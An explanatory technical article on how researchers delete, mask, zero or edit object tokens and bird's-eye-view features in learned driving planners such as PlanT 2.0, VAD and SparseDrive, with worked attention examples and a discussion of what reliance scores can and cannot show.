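# Interventions on object tokens and bird's-eye-view features in driving planners

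## How planners that work on objects and overhead maps are built

A learned driving planner is a neural network, or the last part of one, that outputs the path and speed a vehicle should follow over the next few seconds. Many of these planners work from a description of the scene rather than directly from camera pixels. The description can be a list of nearby road users and road elements, an overhead grid of learned features, or both. It is stored as rows of numbers, so an experimenter can change one row without changing the camera images.

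Suppose a planner brakes as a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The experimenter deletes the pedestrian's entry from the planner's internal list of objects and runs the planner again on the same instant. If the planner no longer brakes, the braking depended on that entry. If it still brakes, something else accounts for the braking, possibly the car ahead, the vehicle's own falling speed, or information about the pedestrian that reached the plan by another path.

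In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) studied a planner that drives in simulation. The planner appeared competent at a construction site marked with traffic cones and a warning sign. When they removed the cones but left the sign, the planned path no longer went around the site.

Deleting an object shows whether a plan depends on it, but not whether the plan should. To address that, *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing finished planners, separately checks whether the object could physically affect the drive.

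### Plans, experts and imitation

A planner's output for the vehicle it controls, called the ego vehicle, is a short sequence of waypoints, which are positions on the ground at several future moments. The original *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) outputs four waypoints, and *VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plans three seconds ahead. Because the waypoints are evenly spaced in time, wide gaps between them mean fast driving and shrinking gaps mean braking. PlanT 2.0 outputs two sequences, one evenly spaced along the road for steering and one evenly spaced in time for speed, so deleting an object token can change the speed without changing the path.

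These planners learn by imitation. An expert drives, a computer records the scene and the expert's path, and training adjusts the network until its waypoints land close to the expert's. In VAD and PlanT the main measure of closeness is

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert w_t - \hat{w}_t \rVert_1$$

where $w_t$ is the expert's position at future step $t$, $\hat{w}_t$ is the planned position, and the bars add up the absolute differences in the two coordinates. PlanT's expert is a rule-based program with access to the true positions of other vehicles and to their actions, which PlanT itself does not get. VAD learns from recordings of real drives.

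This formula has no term for the pedestrian, so a planner scores well if it brakes where the expert braked, whatever part of the input caused the braking. VAD's training also penalizes plans that pass too close to other vehicles' predicted paths, run too near the road edge or point against the lane direction. Those penalties tie the plan to particular objects, but only through the resulting distance or angle, and a planner can produce the same distance by responding to a cue that tends to accompany the object instead of to the object itself.

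*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can fit the recordings almost perfectly by braking when the light is on, but this fails on the road because the light comes on only after the brakes are applied. If the dashboard is masked, the same network has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives well despite having less information.

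The dashboard light and the expert's action are correlated in the recordings because they share a common cause, namely what happened a moment earlier. Once the network drives, its own actions replace the expert's and the correlation breaks. De Haan and colleagues point out that an intervention would reveal that the light doesn't cause the braking, since switching it on or off by hand does not change what the expert does. Deleting an object from a planner is the same kind of intervention, but on the imitator, so it shows what the planner's output depends on and not what caused the expert to act.

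Their evidence from driving comes from earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues, who trained two identical networks on overhead images, one with the car's past trajectory drawn in and one without. The network with the history predicted held-out expert actions better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989). But when driving, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision figures vary widely, so distance is the more reliable measure.

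*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still treats the problem as a hazard and lists two well-known forms of it. In the inertia problem, a planner that receives its own speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a planner with access to past observations learns to repeat its last action. The paper notes that one earlier work instead blamed covariate shift, the drift into situations absent from the recordings. It also says nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another.

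When Jiang and colleagues gave the VAD planner its ego status (speed, acceleration and recent motion), its average distance from the recorded path fell from 0.72 to 0.37 metres. They left ego status out of their main results because they suspected a shortcut. Gerstenecker and colleagues also left the current speed out of PlanT 2.0, after preliminary experiments in which adding it made the driving worse. Reliance on ego motion matters for deletion experiments because a planner that mostly continues its own past motion will change its plan little, whichever object the experimenter removes.

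Planners can also learn shortcuts that rely on the surrounding scene. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a planner whose training data contain braking vehicles mostly at intersections. The planner might learn to associate intersections with slowing down, and then brake at empty ones or react late to a car braking elsewhere. Deleting the car, or the map element that marks the intersection, can test whether a given planner behaves this way.

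### Attention

Deletion mostly acts on attention, the operation by which these networks gather information from a list of vectors. The vector doing the gathering supplies a query $q$. Each item $i$ in the list supplies a key $k_i$, which determines how well it matches the query, and a value $v_i$, which is the content it passes on. With vectors of length $d$,

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i .$$

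The scores $s_i$ measure the match. The softmax turns them into positive weights that sum to one, and the output $o$ is the weighted sum of the values.

If the list holds a pedestrian, a car ahead and a parked car, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Deleting the pedestrian raises the weights on the two cars to 0.73 and 0.27, so the car ahead has three times its earlier weight although nothing about it has changed. The change in the plan after a deletion therefore reflects both the loss of information about the pedestrian and the extra weight on the remaining objects.

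In VAD, a single vector for the ego vehicle is the query, and the vectors for other road users are the keys and values. The ego vector then attends to the map elements in the same way, and a small network turns the result into waypoints. PlanT adds a learned token that represents no object and attends to all the vehicles and route segments.

Items in a list can also attend to each other (self-attention), which mixes information from other items into each object's vector. After one such layer, the vector for the car ahead may contain some information about a pedestrian, so deleting the pedestrian's vector at that point may not fully remove the pedestrian. Deleting it before the first such layer avoids this problem.

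### Lists, queries and grids

PlanT takes a list with one row of attributes, such as position, size and speed, for each nearby vehicle and each of the next stretches of the route. The network converts each row into an object token. In the main experiments the rows come directly from the simulator, which makes PlanT a privileged planner that never has to detect anything. The original list has no pedestrians, so the pedestrian test above could not run on it. PlanT 2.0 adds them, along with construction objects, emergency vehicles, stop signs and traffic lights, and encodes an overhead drawing of the road network as one further token. Because every number in a row has a known meaning, an experimenter can shift a vehicle two metres to the left and know exactly what changed. Gerstenecker and colleagues chose this planner for that reason, since controlled changes to camera images or laser scans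 are slow and difficult.

VAD and SparseDrive start from camera images, so they have to produce their own list of objects. They do this with object queries, which are learned vectors that the network fills with sensor information through attention. VAD uses 300 queries for road users, and a small decoder predicts a location, class and heading from each. Another set of queries produces up to 100 map elements (lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings), each represented as a line of 20 points. *SparseDrive* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) represents each object with a learned feature vector and a box described by eleven numbers for its location, size, heading and velocity.

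Guo and colleagues describe a query as the encoding of one perceived entity. Training encourages this by penalising wrong boxes and classes, but it does not prevent a query that yields the right box for a pedestrian from also encoding the kerb beside them or the cyclist behind. The label on a query is therefore a less reliable guide to its contents than the label on a row in PlanT's list.

To build bird's-eye-view (BEV) features, a network projects what several cameras record onto a grid over the ground around the ego vehicle, with a learned vector in each cell. VAD's standard version uses a grid of 200 by 200 cells. If the grid exactly spans VAD's detection area of 60 by 30 metres, each cell covers 30 by 15 centimetres, and a pedestrian can easily fall across several. Unlike a cell in an occupancy grid, which holds the estimated probability that something occupies that spot, a BEV cell holds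 numbers with no assigned meaning. The features are also not grouped by object, so anyone who wants to delete a pedestrian from the grid must first decide which cells the pedestrian is in.

Planners often use both a BEV grid and queries. In UniAD, introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), queries for road users and map elements read from a BEV grid, and the query that produces the plan later attends to the same grid. The VAD paper describes its scene representation as fully vectorized, but VAD keeps a BEV encoder underneath, as *BEVCast* (2026) notes in its comparison of these designs. Of these three planners, only SparseDrive fills its queries directly from image features, without a grid.

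Tang and colleagues conclude from this that, in VAD, the grid is a common cause of the object queries and the map queries, so the two are correlated before the planner combines them. For example, VAD detects a crossing and the pedestrian on it from the same grid cells.

### Recordings and simulators

Researchers test planners in two ways. In open-loop testing, they give the planner a recorded scene and compare its plan with what the recorded vehicle did next, without carrying out the plan. The scenes usually come from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 real driving scenes of about 20 seconds each, with images from six cameras and labelled objects. The usual scores are the distance between planned and recorded positions and the share of plans that would cause a collision.

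These scores are weak evidence about what a planner relies on. According to Tang and colleagues, about 75% of nuScenes scenes are straight driving. The planners also receive a navigation command (left, right or straight), which *BEVCast* points out comes from the recorded future. Guo and colleagues cite a finding by Li and colleagues that the scores barely change when the perception input is removed. A planner can evidently score well while making little use of information about other road users.

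In closed-loop testing the plans drive the vehicle, so an early mistake changes every later scene. Most of this work uses CARLA, a driving simulator. Its main measure, the driving score, is route completion (the percentage of the route driven) multiplied by an infraction score, which starts at 1 and is reduced by a penalty factor for each collision or traffic violation. Renz and colleagues call the driving score a weighted average, but their numbers fit a product. PlanT's route completion of 93.55% and infraction score of 0.87 gave a driving score of 81.36, which is lower than any average of the two could be. TransFuser, a planner that uses a camera and a laser scanner, had almost the same route completion, but its infraction score of 0.50 reduced its driving score to 47.30.

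Multiplying the penalties can give a planner a higher score for stopping partway through a long route than for finishing it. If each infraction multiplies the score by 0.6 and a planner commits two in each half of a route, it gets 50 × 0.36 = 18 for stopping halfway and 100 × 0.13 = 13 for finishing. Gerstenecker and colleagues use a normalised version of the score on their longest routes to avoid this.

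A planner's performance on recorded data is weak evidence of how well it drives. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, classes the evidence for both UniAD and VAD as open-loop on nuScenes or otherwise limited. VAD was also tested closed-loop in CARLA, scoring 64.29 on short routes and 30.31 on long ones. UniAD was among the best open-loop planners when it appeared, yet in the results that Gerstenecker and colleagues collected for CARLA's official validation routes, it completed 1.42% of the distance, while PlanT 2.0 completed 90.6%. The routes average 12.4 kilometres and include many difficult situations, and PlanT 2.0 had the true positions of everything around it, so this is not a fair comparison of the two designs.

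A deletion experiment can run on recorded frames or in closed loop. On a recorded frame, it is easy to run because it needs no score, only the same planner's plans before and after the deletion. But it can't show whether a shift of a few centimetres would fade by the next frame or grow into a collision. Guo and colleagues audited SparseDrive this way on recorded frames and left the closed-loop test to future work.

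## What it means to delete or change an object inside a planner

To delete an object from a planner, an experimenter must either replace it with something else or close the gap it leaves, and the network then computes a plan from the result. Different ways of doing this give different plans for the same scene. A report that the plan moved by a metre "without the pedestrian" is therefore incomplete unless it includes how the experimenter removed the pedestrian.

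### The operations

To mask an object, the experimenter sets its attention score to minus infinity, which reduces its attention weight to zero. Removing the object's row from the list has the same effect, as long as nothing else in the network depends on the list's length or order.

Zeroing keeps the object's place in the list but replaces its contents with zeros. The meaning of the zeros depends on where the experimenter writes them. A row in PlanT 2.0's list gives an object's position relative to the ego vehicle, so a row of zeros would describe an object at the ego vehicle's own position. Writing the zeros later, into the key and value used by attention, avoids this, but the empty entry still takes attention weight from the other entries.

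Another option is to substitute an average vector, or a null vector that stands for "no object". However, averaging a car four metres to the left with a car four metres to the right gives a car in the ego vehicle's lane. With learned queries, nobody knows in advance what the average describes. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) sets one internal feature of an end-to-end driving model to its mean over a dataset and records how far the model's outputs move. These features are patterns that a second network extracts from the model's activations, so the mean represents a typical amount of a pattern, not a missing road user.

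An attribute edit keeps the object and changes a property such as its position, speed or class. Guo and colleagues define a test of this kind for objects that ought to matter. They change such an object, for instance by making the car ahead brake, and check which way the plan moves:

$$\text{CRI} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\langle a' - a,\ \Delta^{*}\rangle > 0\}\big]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the plans before and after the edit, and $\Delta^{*}$ is the direction a correct plan would move in. The score is the share of cases where the plan moves at least partly in that direction. A planner that slows slightly scores the same as one that stops, so a high score is not evidence that the response was large enough.

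Insertion adds an object that was never in the scene. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested trajectory predictors, networks that forecast where a road user will go next, by adding random neighbours from another moment or another scene. These neighbours should contribute nothing to the forecast, but *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) reports that they received almost the same credit as real ones. Guo and colleagues use insertion to test their repair method, which removes suspect objects from the planner's input. They insert an irrelevant object well to the side of the road after running their audit, so the repair cannot pass the test just by having already deleted that object.

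All of these interventions can apply to several objects at once. Deleting a set matters a great deal when objects duplicate each other.

### Reliance as a number

Guo and colleagues measure reliance on object $i$ as the distance between two plans:

$$r_i = \lVert f(Q, e) - f(Q_{\setminus i}, e) \rVert$$

$f$ is the planner, $Q$ the list of object tokens or queries, $e$ the ego status, and $Q_{\setminus i}$ the list after the deletion.

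Deleting a pedestrian does not change the ego status, so if the ego vehicle had already slowed for the pedestrian, its reduced speed stays in the input.

The bar heights also depend on how displacement is calculated. Guo and colleagues take the Euclidean length of the change across all waypoint coordinates together, while other studies average the displacement per waypoint. If a deletion shifts each of SparseDrive's six waypoints by one metre, the first calculation gives 2.45 and the second gives 1. To compare objects within a frame, Guo and colleagues then divide each result by the largest in that frame, so the top object always scores 1, even when no deletion moves the plan noticeably.

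Some of the measured change can be noise. PlanT 2.0 encodes each object's place in the list, so reordering the same objects alters the plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, measured this before removing every object within range, one at a time, in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. In 99% of cases, reordering changed the planned speed by at most 2.0 m/s and the path by at most 1.5 metres on average. They count an object as relevant only if its removal exceeds one of these limits:

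$$R_i = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v_i}{2.0},\ \frac{\text{ADE}_i}{1.5}\right) > 1$$

$\Delta v_i$ is the change in planned speed, and $\text{ADE}_i$ is the average distance between the two paths. The limits are wide enough that an object counts as irrelevant if it lowers the planned speed by 6 km/h without changing the path.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) makes a more optimistic case for removing tokens outright. It argues that a vision transformer can discard some image patches without the distortion that blacked-out regions cause in older convolutional networks. But an image patch normally keeps its position code when its neighbours are removed, whereas removing an object from PlanT 2.0's list can move every later object up a place. Masking the object instead would leave the others where they are.

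### One scene, three answers

Suppose an ego query attends to a lead car, a pedestrian and a parked car, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their values ask the ego vehicle to slow by 6, 4 and 0 m/s, and the planned slowing is the weighted average:

$$\frac{6e^{2} + 4e^{1} + 0e^{0}}{e^{2} + e^{1} + e^{0}} = 4.97 \text{ m/s}$$

Now delete the lead car. Masking drops its term from the top and the bottom of the fraction. Zeroing its key and value gives it a score of 0 and a request of 0, so it adds $e^{0} = 1$ to the bottom and nothing to the top. Substituting the mean key and value of the three tokens gives it the mean score, 1, and the mean request, 3.33:

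$$\text{mask: } \frac{4e}{e+1} = 2.92 \qquad \text{zero: } \frac{4e}{1+e+1} = 2.30 \qquad \text{mean: } \frac{3.33e + 4e}{e+e+1} = 3.10$$

Reliance on the lead car is therefore 2.05, 2.67 or 1.87 m/s, depending on the intervention. Zeroing only the value and leaving the key alone would give 3.99 m/s. Masking gives a lower figure, 2.05 m/s, because it also raises the pedestrian's weight from 0.24 to 0.73, so the pedestrian supplies much of the slowing that the lead car used to supply.

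The choice matters more for the other two objects. The table gives the change in planned slowing, in m/s, when the experimenter deletes each object in turn.

| Deleted object | Masking | Zero key and value | Mean key and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car | −2.05 | −2.67 | −1.87 |
| Pedestrian | +0.31 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Parked car | +0.49 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

Masking the pedestrian makes the planner slow more, because the pedestrian's weight moves to the lead car, which contributes more slowing. Zeroing the pedestrian makes the planner slow less. Reliance doesn't record the direction of a change, so these opposite effects would appear as similar figures, 0.31 and 0.25. Masking also ranks the parked car above the pedestrian, although the parked car contributes no slowing, because its presence was diluting the other objects' contributions.

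For a single attention step like this one, reliance under masking has a simple form. If $a_i$ is the object's weight, $v_i$ its request and $o$ the original output, then

$$r_i = \frac{a_i}{1 - a_i}\,\lvert v_i - o \rvert .$$

A planner can therefore rely little on an object with a large attention weight, if the object's contribution is close to what the planner would have produced without it. Real planners have several layers, so the formula doesn't apply to them exactly, but it shows one reason attention weights are a poor substitute for deletion.

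Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested that substitution on PlanT 2.0. They ranked objects by total attention, marked those above the first sharp drop as relevant, and compared the result with the effects of removing objects. On straight single-lane roads with one relevant object, the attention method identified it 98.3% of the time. On straight multi-lane roads with two relevant objects, it identified 48.6% of them. The method also marked many objects whose removal had little effect. On straight single-lane roads, when it marked only one object, that object was relevant only 27.9% of the time, even at the strictest setting tested. In one of their examples, the method marks a car ahead that is leaving an intersection and misses the car crossing the ego vehicle's path.

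The 27.9% probably makes attention look somewhat worse than it is, since the wide noise limits cause many mildly influential objects to be counted as errors. The missed objects are stronger evidence against attention, because each moved the plan by more than the limits.

### What the replacement value adds

Researchers who study language models met the same problem earlier with ablation, which means switching off parts of a network to see what each part does. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of overwriting a component. The network loses the information the component carried, and it may also receive false information from the replacement. They call the second effect spoofing. Zeroing a lead car's token could spoof a planner if the zeroed token resembles some other object, or if it is unlike any token the planner received in training.

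To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant vector that does the least damage on average over many inputs:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

$M(x)$ is the network's normal output on input $x$, $M(x,a)$ is its output when the constant $a$ replaces the component, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the discrepancy between them. The constant must be the same for all inputs, because otherwise the best replacement for the lead car in each scene would be its original representation, and the output would not change.

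Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences that require it to work out who receives an object. For the median component, substituting the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as substituting zeros, 33.0% as much as substituting the mean, and 17.7% as much as substituting the component's value from a random other input. The best constant can never do more damage than the other replacements, by construction, so only the size of the gap is informative. By their account, about nine tenths of the damage typically measured by zeroing came from the zeros and not from the lost information.

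Later work suggests that the choice of replacement value affects magnitudes more than broad conclusions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) switched off groups of components in five language models, first by zeroing them and then by replacing them with means, and reached the same conclusions. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), one block of GPT-2 small ranked first for recalling facts under zeroing, mean replacement and swapping with another input, but the size of the effect differed. Similarly, the lead car ranks first in every column of the table above, with three different figures. But reliance is a magnitude, so an audit that flags objects above a fixed threshold may flag different ones if the replacement value changes.

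The choice of replacement value matters much more when the experimenter replaces almost everything. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found small groups of components behind a language model's next-word predictions. Replacing a group changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with values from other inputs. When Oskin instead kept the group and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with values from other inputs. Zeros looked better because much of the rest of the network's output makes the predicted word less likely, and zeroing removed that output too. A planner may well show the same pattern when an experimenter deletes all but one or two road users.

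Estimates from swapped-in values contain interaction effects, which grow as the new value moves further from the original, according to a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues cited in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found, across a wide range of methods, that the altered vectors are often ones the network would never produce by itself.

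Replacement can also bias the output in one direction. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a classifier that detects a tumour in a brain scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when they black out patches that don't cover the tumour. They correct this by fitting a linear adjustment to the model's outputs on altered inputs. They advise fitting a separate adjustment for each fraction of the input removed, because the bias varies with that fraction.

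A comparable check on a planner would be to delete distant, harmless objects over many frames and see whether the plans become consistently faster or slower. In the three-object scene, masking would make them slower, because removing an object whose contribution is zero gives more weight to the contributions of the others.

Guo and colleagues are inconsistent about how they remove an object. They define removal as replacing the object with a mean query or a null token, but in their SparseDrive experiment they set the object's feature vector to zero. Their reliance figures for SparseDrive therefore measure the effect of zeroing.

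### Two reasons to brake

Deleting an object can leave the plan unchanged even when the object matters. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes an ego vehicle waiting to turn left at a T-junction while two cars approach. Removing either car doesn't change the plan, because the ego vehicle still has to wait for the other, so both cars appear irrelevant.

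Attention can produce nearly the same result without any understanding of junctions. Suppose two approaching cars each have a score of 2 and a request to slow by 6 m/s, while a parked car has a score and request of 0. The planned slowing is 5.62 m/s. Masking one approaching car reduces it to 5.28, a reliance of 0.33. Masking both reduces it to zero, a reliance of 5.62. By the masking formula, removing one approaching car has little effect because its request is already close to the average.

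Deleting objects in pairs would catch this case, but it takes much more computation. SparseDrive's planning head attends to its 50 most confident detections. Deleting them one at a time takes 50 extra runs of that head per frame, and deleting every pair takes 1,225. Deleting pairs would still miss three cars that duplicate each other. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. Their audit scores one query at a time, so it can miss a shortcut that the planner spreads thinly over many queries. They leave testing sets of queries to future work.

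Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle duplicates by averaging over every possible set. For $n$ objects, with $v(S)$ the planner's output when only the objects in $S$ are present,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This is the average change that object $i$ makes when objects join the scene in random order. If the parked car is always present, each approaching car adds 5.28 when it comes first and 0.33 when it comes second. Each car's average is therefore 2.81, and the two averages sum to the full 5.62.

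Calculating Shapley values exactly for $n$ objects takes $2^n$ runs, which is about 17 million for 24 objects and about $10^{15}$ for 50. Researchers therefore sample some of the orders in which objects can be added, which takes roughly one run per object for each order. Even so, Jost and colleagues limited part of their analysis to scenes with at most 24 road users. Many of the sampled sets also contain almost no objects, and Oskin found that the value used to replace deleted objects mattered most in that situation.

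Makansi and colleagues rejected zeros, means and random samples as replacements for a neighbour because each still passes some signal to the network. Instead, they cut the connection between the neighbour and the road user whose path they were forecasting. This is close to masking, and it has the same side effect in a network that averages over neighbours, where each remaining neighbour gets a larger share of the average.

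An experimenter who deletes an object by replacing it at random can draw the replacement from the whole dataset or only from scenes that resemble the rest of the current one. If a pedestrian stands at a crossing, the restricted draw will often supply another pedestrian at a crossing, and the deletion will seem to have no effect. Makansi and colleagues cite an argument by Janzing and colleagues that the unrestricted draw is correct, because removing a feature is an intervention and its replacement should not depend on the other features.

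Both studies of trajectory predictors measured forecasting error against the recorded future, so their figures show whether a neighbour improved the forecast, not how much it changed the output. Makansi and colleagues found that predictors made no use of neighbours on the usual benchmarks, including nuScenes. Jost and colleagues, working with newer networks, found instead that neighbours had considerable influence but that the helpful and harmful contributions nearly cancelled. For a predictor called QEANet, the average error was 1.12 metres with no neighbours, 1.05 with all of them, and 0.96 with only the helpful ones. The last figure makes the method look better than it is, because Jost and colleagues used the recorded future to choose the helpful neighbours.

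They also trained QEANet five times, changing only the random seed. The five copies agreed on which neighbours were helpful only slightly more often than chance, although a single copy gave consistent answers when rerun. A Shapley value or a reliance figure may therefore apply only to one trained network, and not to others with the same design.

Lusvarghi and colleagues avoid the T-junction problem with less computation. They add each object by itself to an empty road and measure how far the plan moves from the empty-road plan. Either approaching car alone makes the ego vehicle wait, so both count as relevant. They ran the test on Autoware, an open-source driving system, by feeding the simulator's object data straight into its planning modules. Autoware can return exactly the same plan for the same input, so they could treat any change above zero as relevant. The order effect rules out a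 zero threshold for PlanT 2.0.

Adding objects one at a time has the opposite weakness, because it can miss objects that affect the plan only in combination. In a scene from Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, two slow vehicles block both lanes ahead and force the ego vehicle to slow down. Removing either one changes the plan, so deletion finds both. On an otherwise empty road, the vehicle in the neighbouring lane would block nothing, so the insertion test would probably miss it. Using both tests takes only two runs per object and catches both patterns, but not every combination of three or more objects.

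### What a changed plan establishes

If deleting the pedestrian's entry changes the plan by more than the noise, then the plan depends on that entry under that method of deletion. This dependence is a property of the network, and the experiment measures it directly.

Reliance alone does not establish that the planner braked because of the pedestrian. Each car at the T-junction has a reliance of zero despite being a reason to wait, while the parked car, which gives no reason to slow, has a reliance of 0.49 under masking. The explanation is more credible if several replacement values agree, if the pedestrian alone on an empty road also causes braking, and if moving the pedestrian gradually away from the road weakens the braking. These tests do not address whether the planner should depend on the pedestrian.

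It is an even larger step to conclude that the planner would drive correctly if the pedestrian were absent from the road, because deleting the pedestrian's token leaves other road users' reactions to the pedestrian in the scene. If the car ahead is braking for the pedestrian, its token still describes a braking car after the deletion, although the car would not be braking on a road without the pedestrian. The ego vehicle would also have been going faster.

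Removing the object earlier in the system narrows this gap but does not close it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes an object from the camera images and reruns the whole model, which then writes a new explanation and a new path. The test keeps the recorded history of the ego vehicle's motion, so the input still includes any braking that the object had already caused. Similarly, in the empty-road test on Autoware, each added car comes with its true future path from a simulation full of traffic, so a car that slowed for another vehicle still slows when it is alone.

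A full test would restart the drive before the pedestrian appeared, let the other road users behave as they would without the pedestrian, and judge the resulting drive against some standard of good driving.

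## Editing the list of objects a planner receives: PlanT and PlanT 2.0

Deletion is easiest to interpret when the list of objects is the planner's actual input. If an experimenter removes a traffic cone from PlanT 2.0's list, no other input shows where the cone was, because the planner has no camera image and its overhead drawing contains only roads and lane markings. Any remaining evidence is indirect, such as another car steering around the cone.

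### An early precedent

Waymo, a self-driving car company, ran a test of this kind in 2018 on a planner that took a set of overhead drawings as input. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes the planner, a network trained on about 60 days of recorded human driving. Each drawing covers 80 by 80 metres. One shows lanes, kerbs, crossings and stop signs, another shows other road users as plain boxes, and others show the traffic lights, the speed limits, the route and the ego vehicle's past positions. A separate perception system supplies the objects.

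The experimenters let the network drive in simulation with an object drawn and then without it. They used 20 scenarios for stop signs and 20 for other vehicles, and report correct behaviour in all 40. Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018), an article for a general audience, describes an example of each. The ego vehicle comes to a full stop at a stop sign, but not after the experimenters erase the sign. It waits behind other vehicles, and continues along its path when they are gone.

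Bansal and colleagues conclude that the network responds to the correct features. One serious alternative is a form of the copycat problem, in which the network stops at a sign only because it is already slowing down. To discourage this, they hid the past positions in half of the training examples. The stop-sign result rules this alternative out, since erasing the sign would have made no difference if the network had still been stopping because of its own deceleration or the shape of the junction.

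But the test only removed objects that should matter, so a network that stops for any stop sign in view, even one facing a side street, would also pass. To catch that fault, an experimenter has to move the object to a place where it should have no effect. Erasing all the other vehicles at once also does not show which of them the network was responding to.

### PlanT's tokens and its relevance test

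Each row in the original PlanT's list has six numbers:

$$o_i = (z_i,\ x_i,\ y_i,\ \varphi_i,\ w_i,\ h_i)$$

For a vehicle, $z_i$ is its speed, and for a route segment it is the segment's place in the order. The other five numbers describe a box on the ground: its position relative to the ego vehicle, its orientation and its two side lengths. The network turns the row into a token by multiplying it by a learned matrix $W$ and adding a constant vector that marks the type:

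$$e_i = W o_i + c_{\text{type}}$$

Because this step is linear, moving a vehicle two metres to the left shifts its token by exactly twice one column of $W$, whatever else is in the scene. A very small turn, however, can produce a large jump in the token, because PlanT measures orientation from 0 to $2\pi$ and the turn can take a car from one end of that range to the other.

The original PlanT's list contains vehicles within 30 metres and the next two route segments, but not the ego vehicle. A red traffic light enters the part of the network that produces the waypoints as a yes-or-no flag, not as a token in the list, so deleting tokens can't remove its effect.

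Renz and colleagues wanted to know whether PlanT could pick out the vehicle that matters most, and they used the rule-based expert to judge. The expert normally checks for collisions with every vehicle and brakes because of a single one. In the test, PlanT first processes the scene without driving and ranks the vehicles. The expert then drives with information about only the top-ranked vehicle. If the ranking favours a harmless parked car over one about to cross the ego vehicle's path, the expert may drive straight into the crossing car. The result is the relative filtered driving score:

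$$\text{RFDS} = 100 \times \frac{\text{expert's driving score with only the top-ranked vehicle}}{\text{expert's driving score with all vehicles}}$$

Ranking vehicles by how near they are gives a score of 29.13. Renz and colleagues also tested PlanCNN, a comparison planner that receives the same information as PlanT as an overhead picture. They erased each vehicle from the picture in turn and ranked the vehicles by how far the waypoints moved, which gave 82.83. For PlanT, they ranked vehicles by the total attention each received across all layers, which gave 96.82. These scores are percentages of the unrestricted expert's driving score, which was 76.91 on this benchmark, so they correspond to driving scores of roughly 22, 64 and 74.

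The expert therefore performs almost as well when it relies on the object PlanT ranks first. In one scene, two nearby cars are pulling away quickly, and PlanT gives more attention to a car beyond them that the ego vehicle would hit if it didn't brake. But PlanT sometimes gives the most attention to a vehicle close behind and misses the relevant one.

However, the score measures whether the ranking suits the expert, without using PlanT's own waypoints. PlanT could therefore score 96.82 even if it attended to the right car and then planned a path that hit it. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found a mismatch between attention and planning in PlanT 2.0, where attention often missed vehicles whose removal changed the plan.

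The comparison also doesn't show that attention ranks vehicles better than deletion does, because the two scores differ in both planner and ranking method. Ranking PlanT's vehicles by deletion would have separated the effects of planner and method, but Renz and colleagues report no such result. Deletion may also be at a disadvantage in this test, because it underrates cars that duplicate each other, like the two at the T-junction. PlanCNN's worst errors came in crowded scenes and when merging, where such duplicates seem likely.

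### The PlanT 2.0 edits

PlanT 2.0 learned from PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that can complete all the scenarios in the current version of CARLA's driving test. To test the planner's own output, Gerstenecker and colleagues edited the input for individual scenes by hand and compared each new plan with what they thought a competent driver would do.

In CARLA's standard construction-site scenario, a large warning sign and a row of cones block the ego vehicle's lane, and the vehicle has to go around them. Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the site into the opposite lane, where the right response is to stay in lane. The planned path still swerved as if the site were straight ahead. The path also changed when they moved the site to the right, beside the ego vehicle's lane.

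With the site back in place and only the cones removed, the planned path ran straight into the warning sign. The cones evidently trigger a fixed manoeuvre that depends little on which lane they are in. If nothing else had been in the way, deleting the cones would not have revealed this, because a planner that avoids cones correctly should also change its path when they disappear. The change is also too large to be a side effect of reordering the list, which rarely moves the path by more than 1.5 metres, whereas going around the site takes about a lane's width.

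The paper attributes this behavior to the lack of variety among CARLA's obstacles. The object list probably made the problem worse, because it includes static objects only if they belong to a construction scenario. During training, a static object ahead therefore nearly always meant that the ego vehicle had to change lanes. A network could fit those data without comparing the object's sideways position with the ego vehicle's lane.

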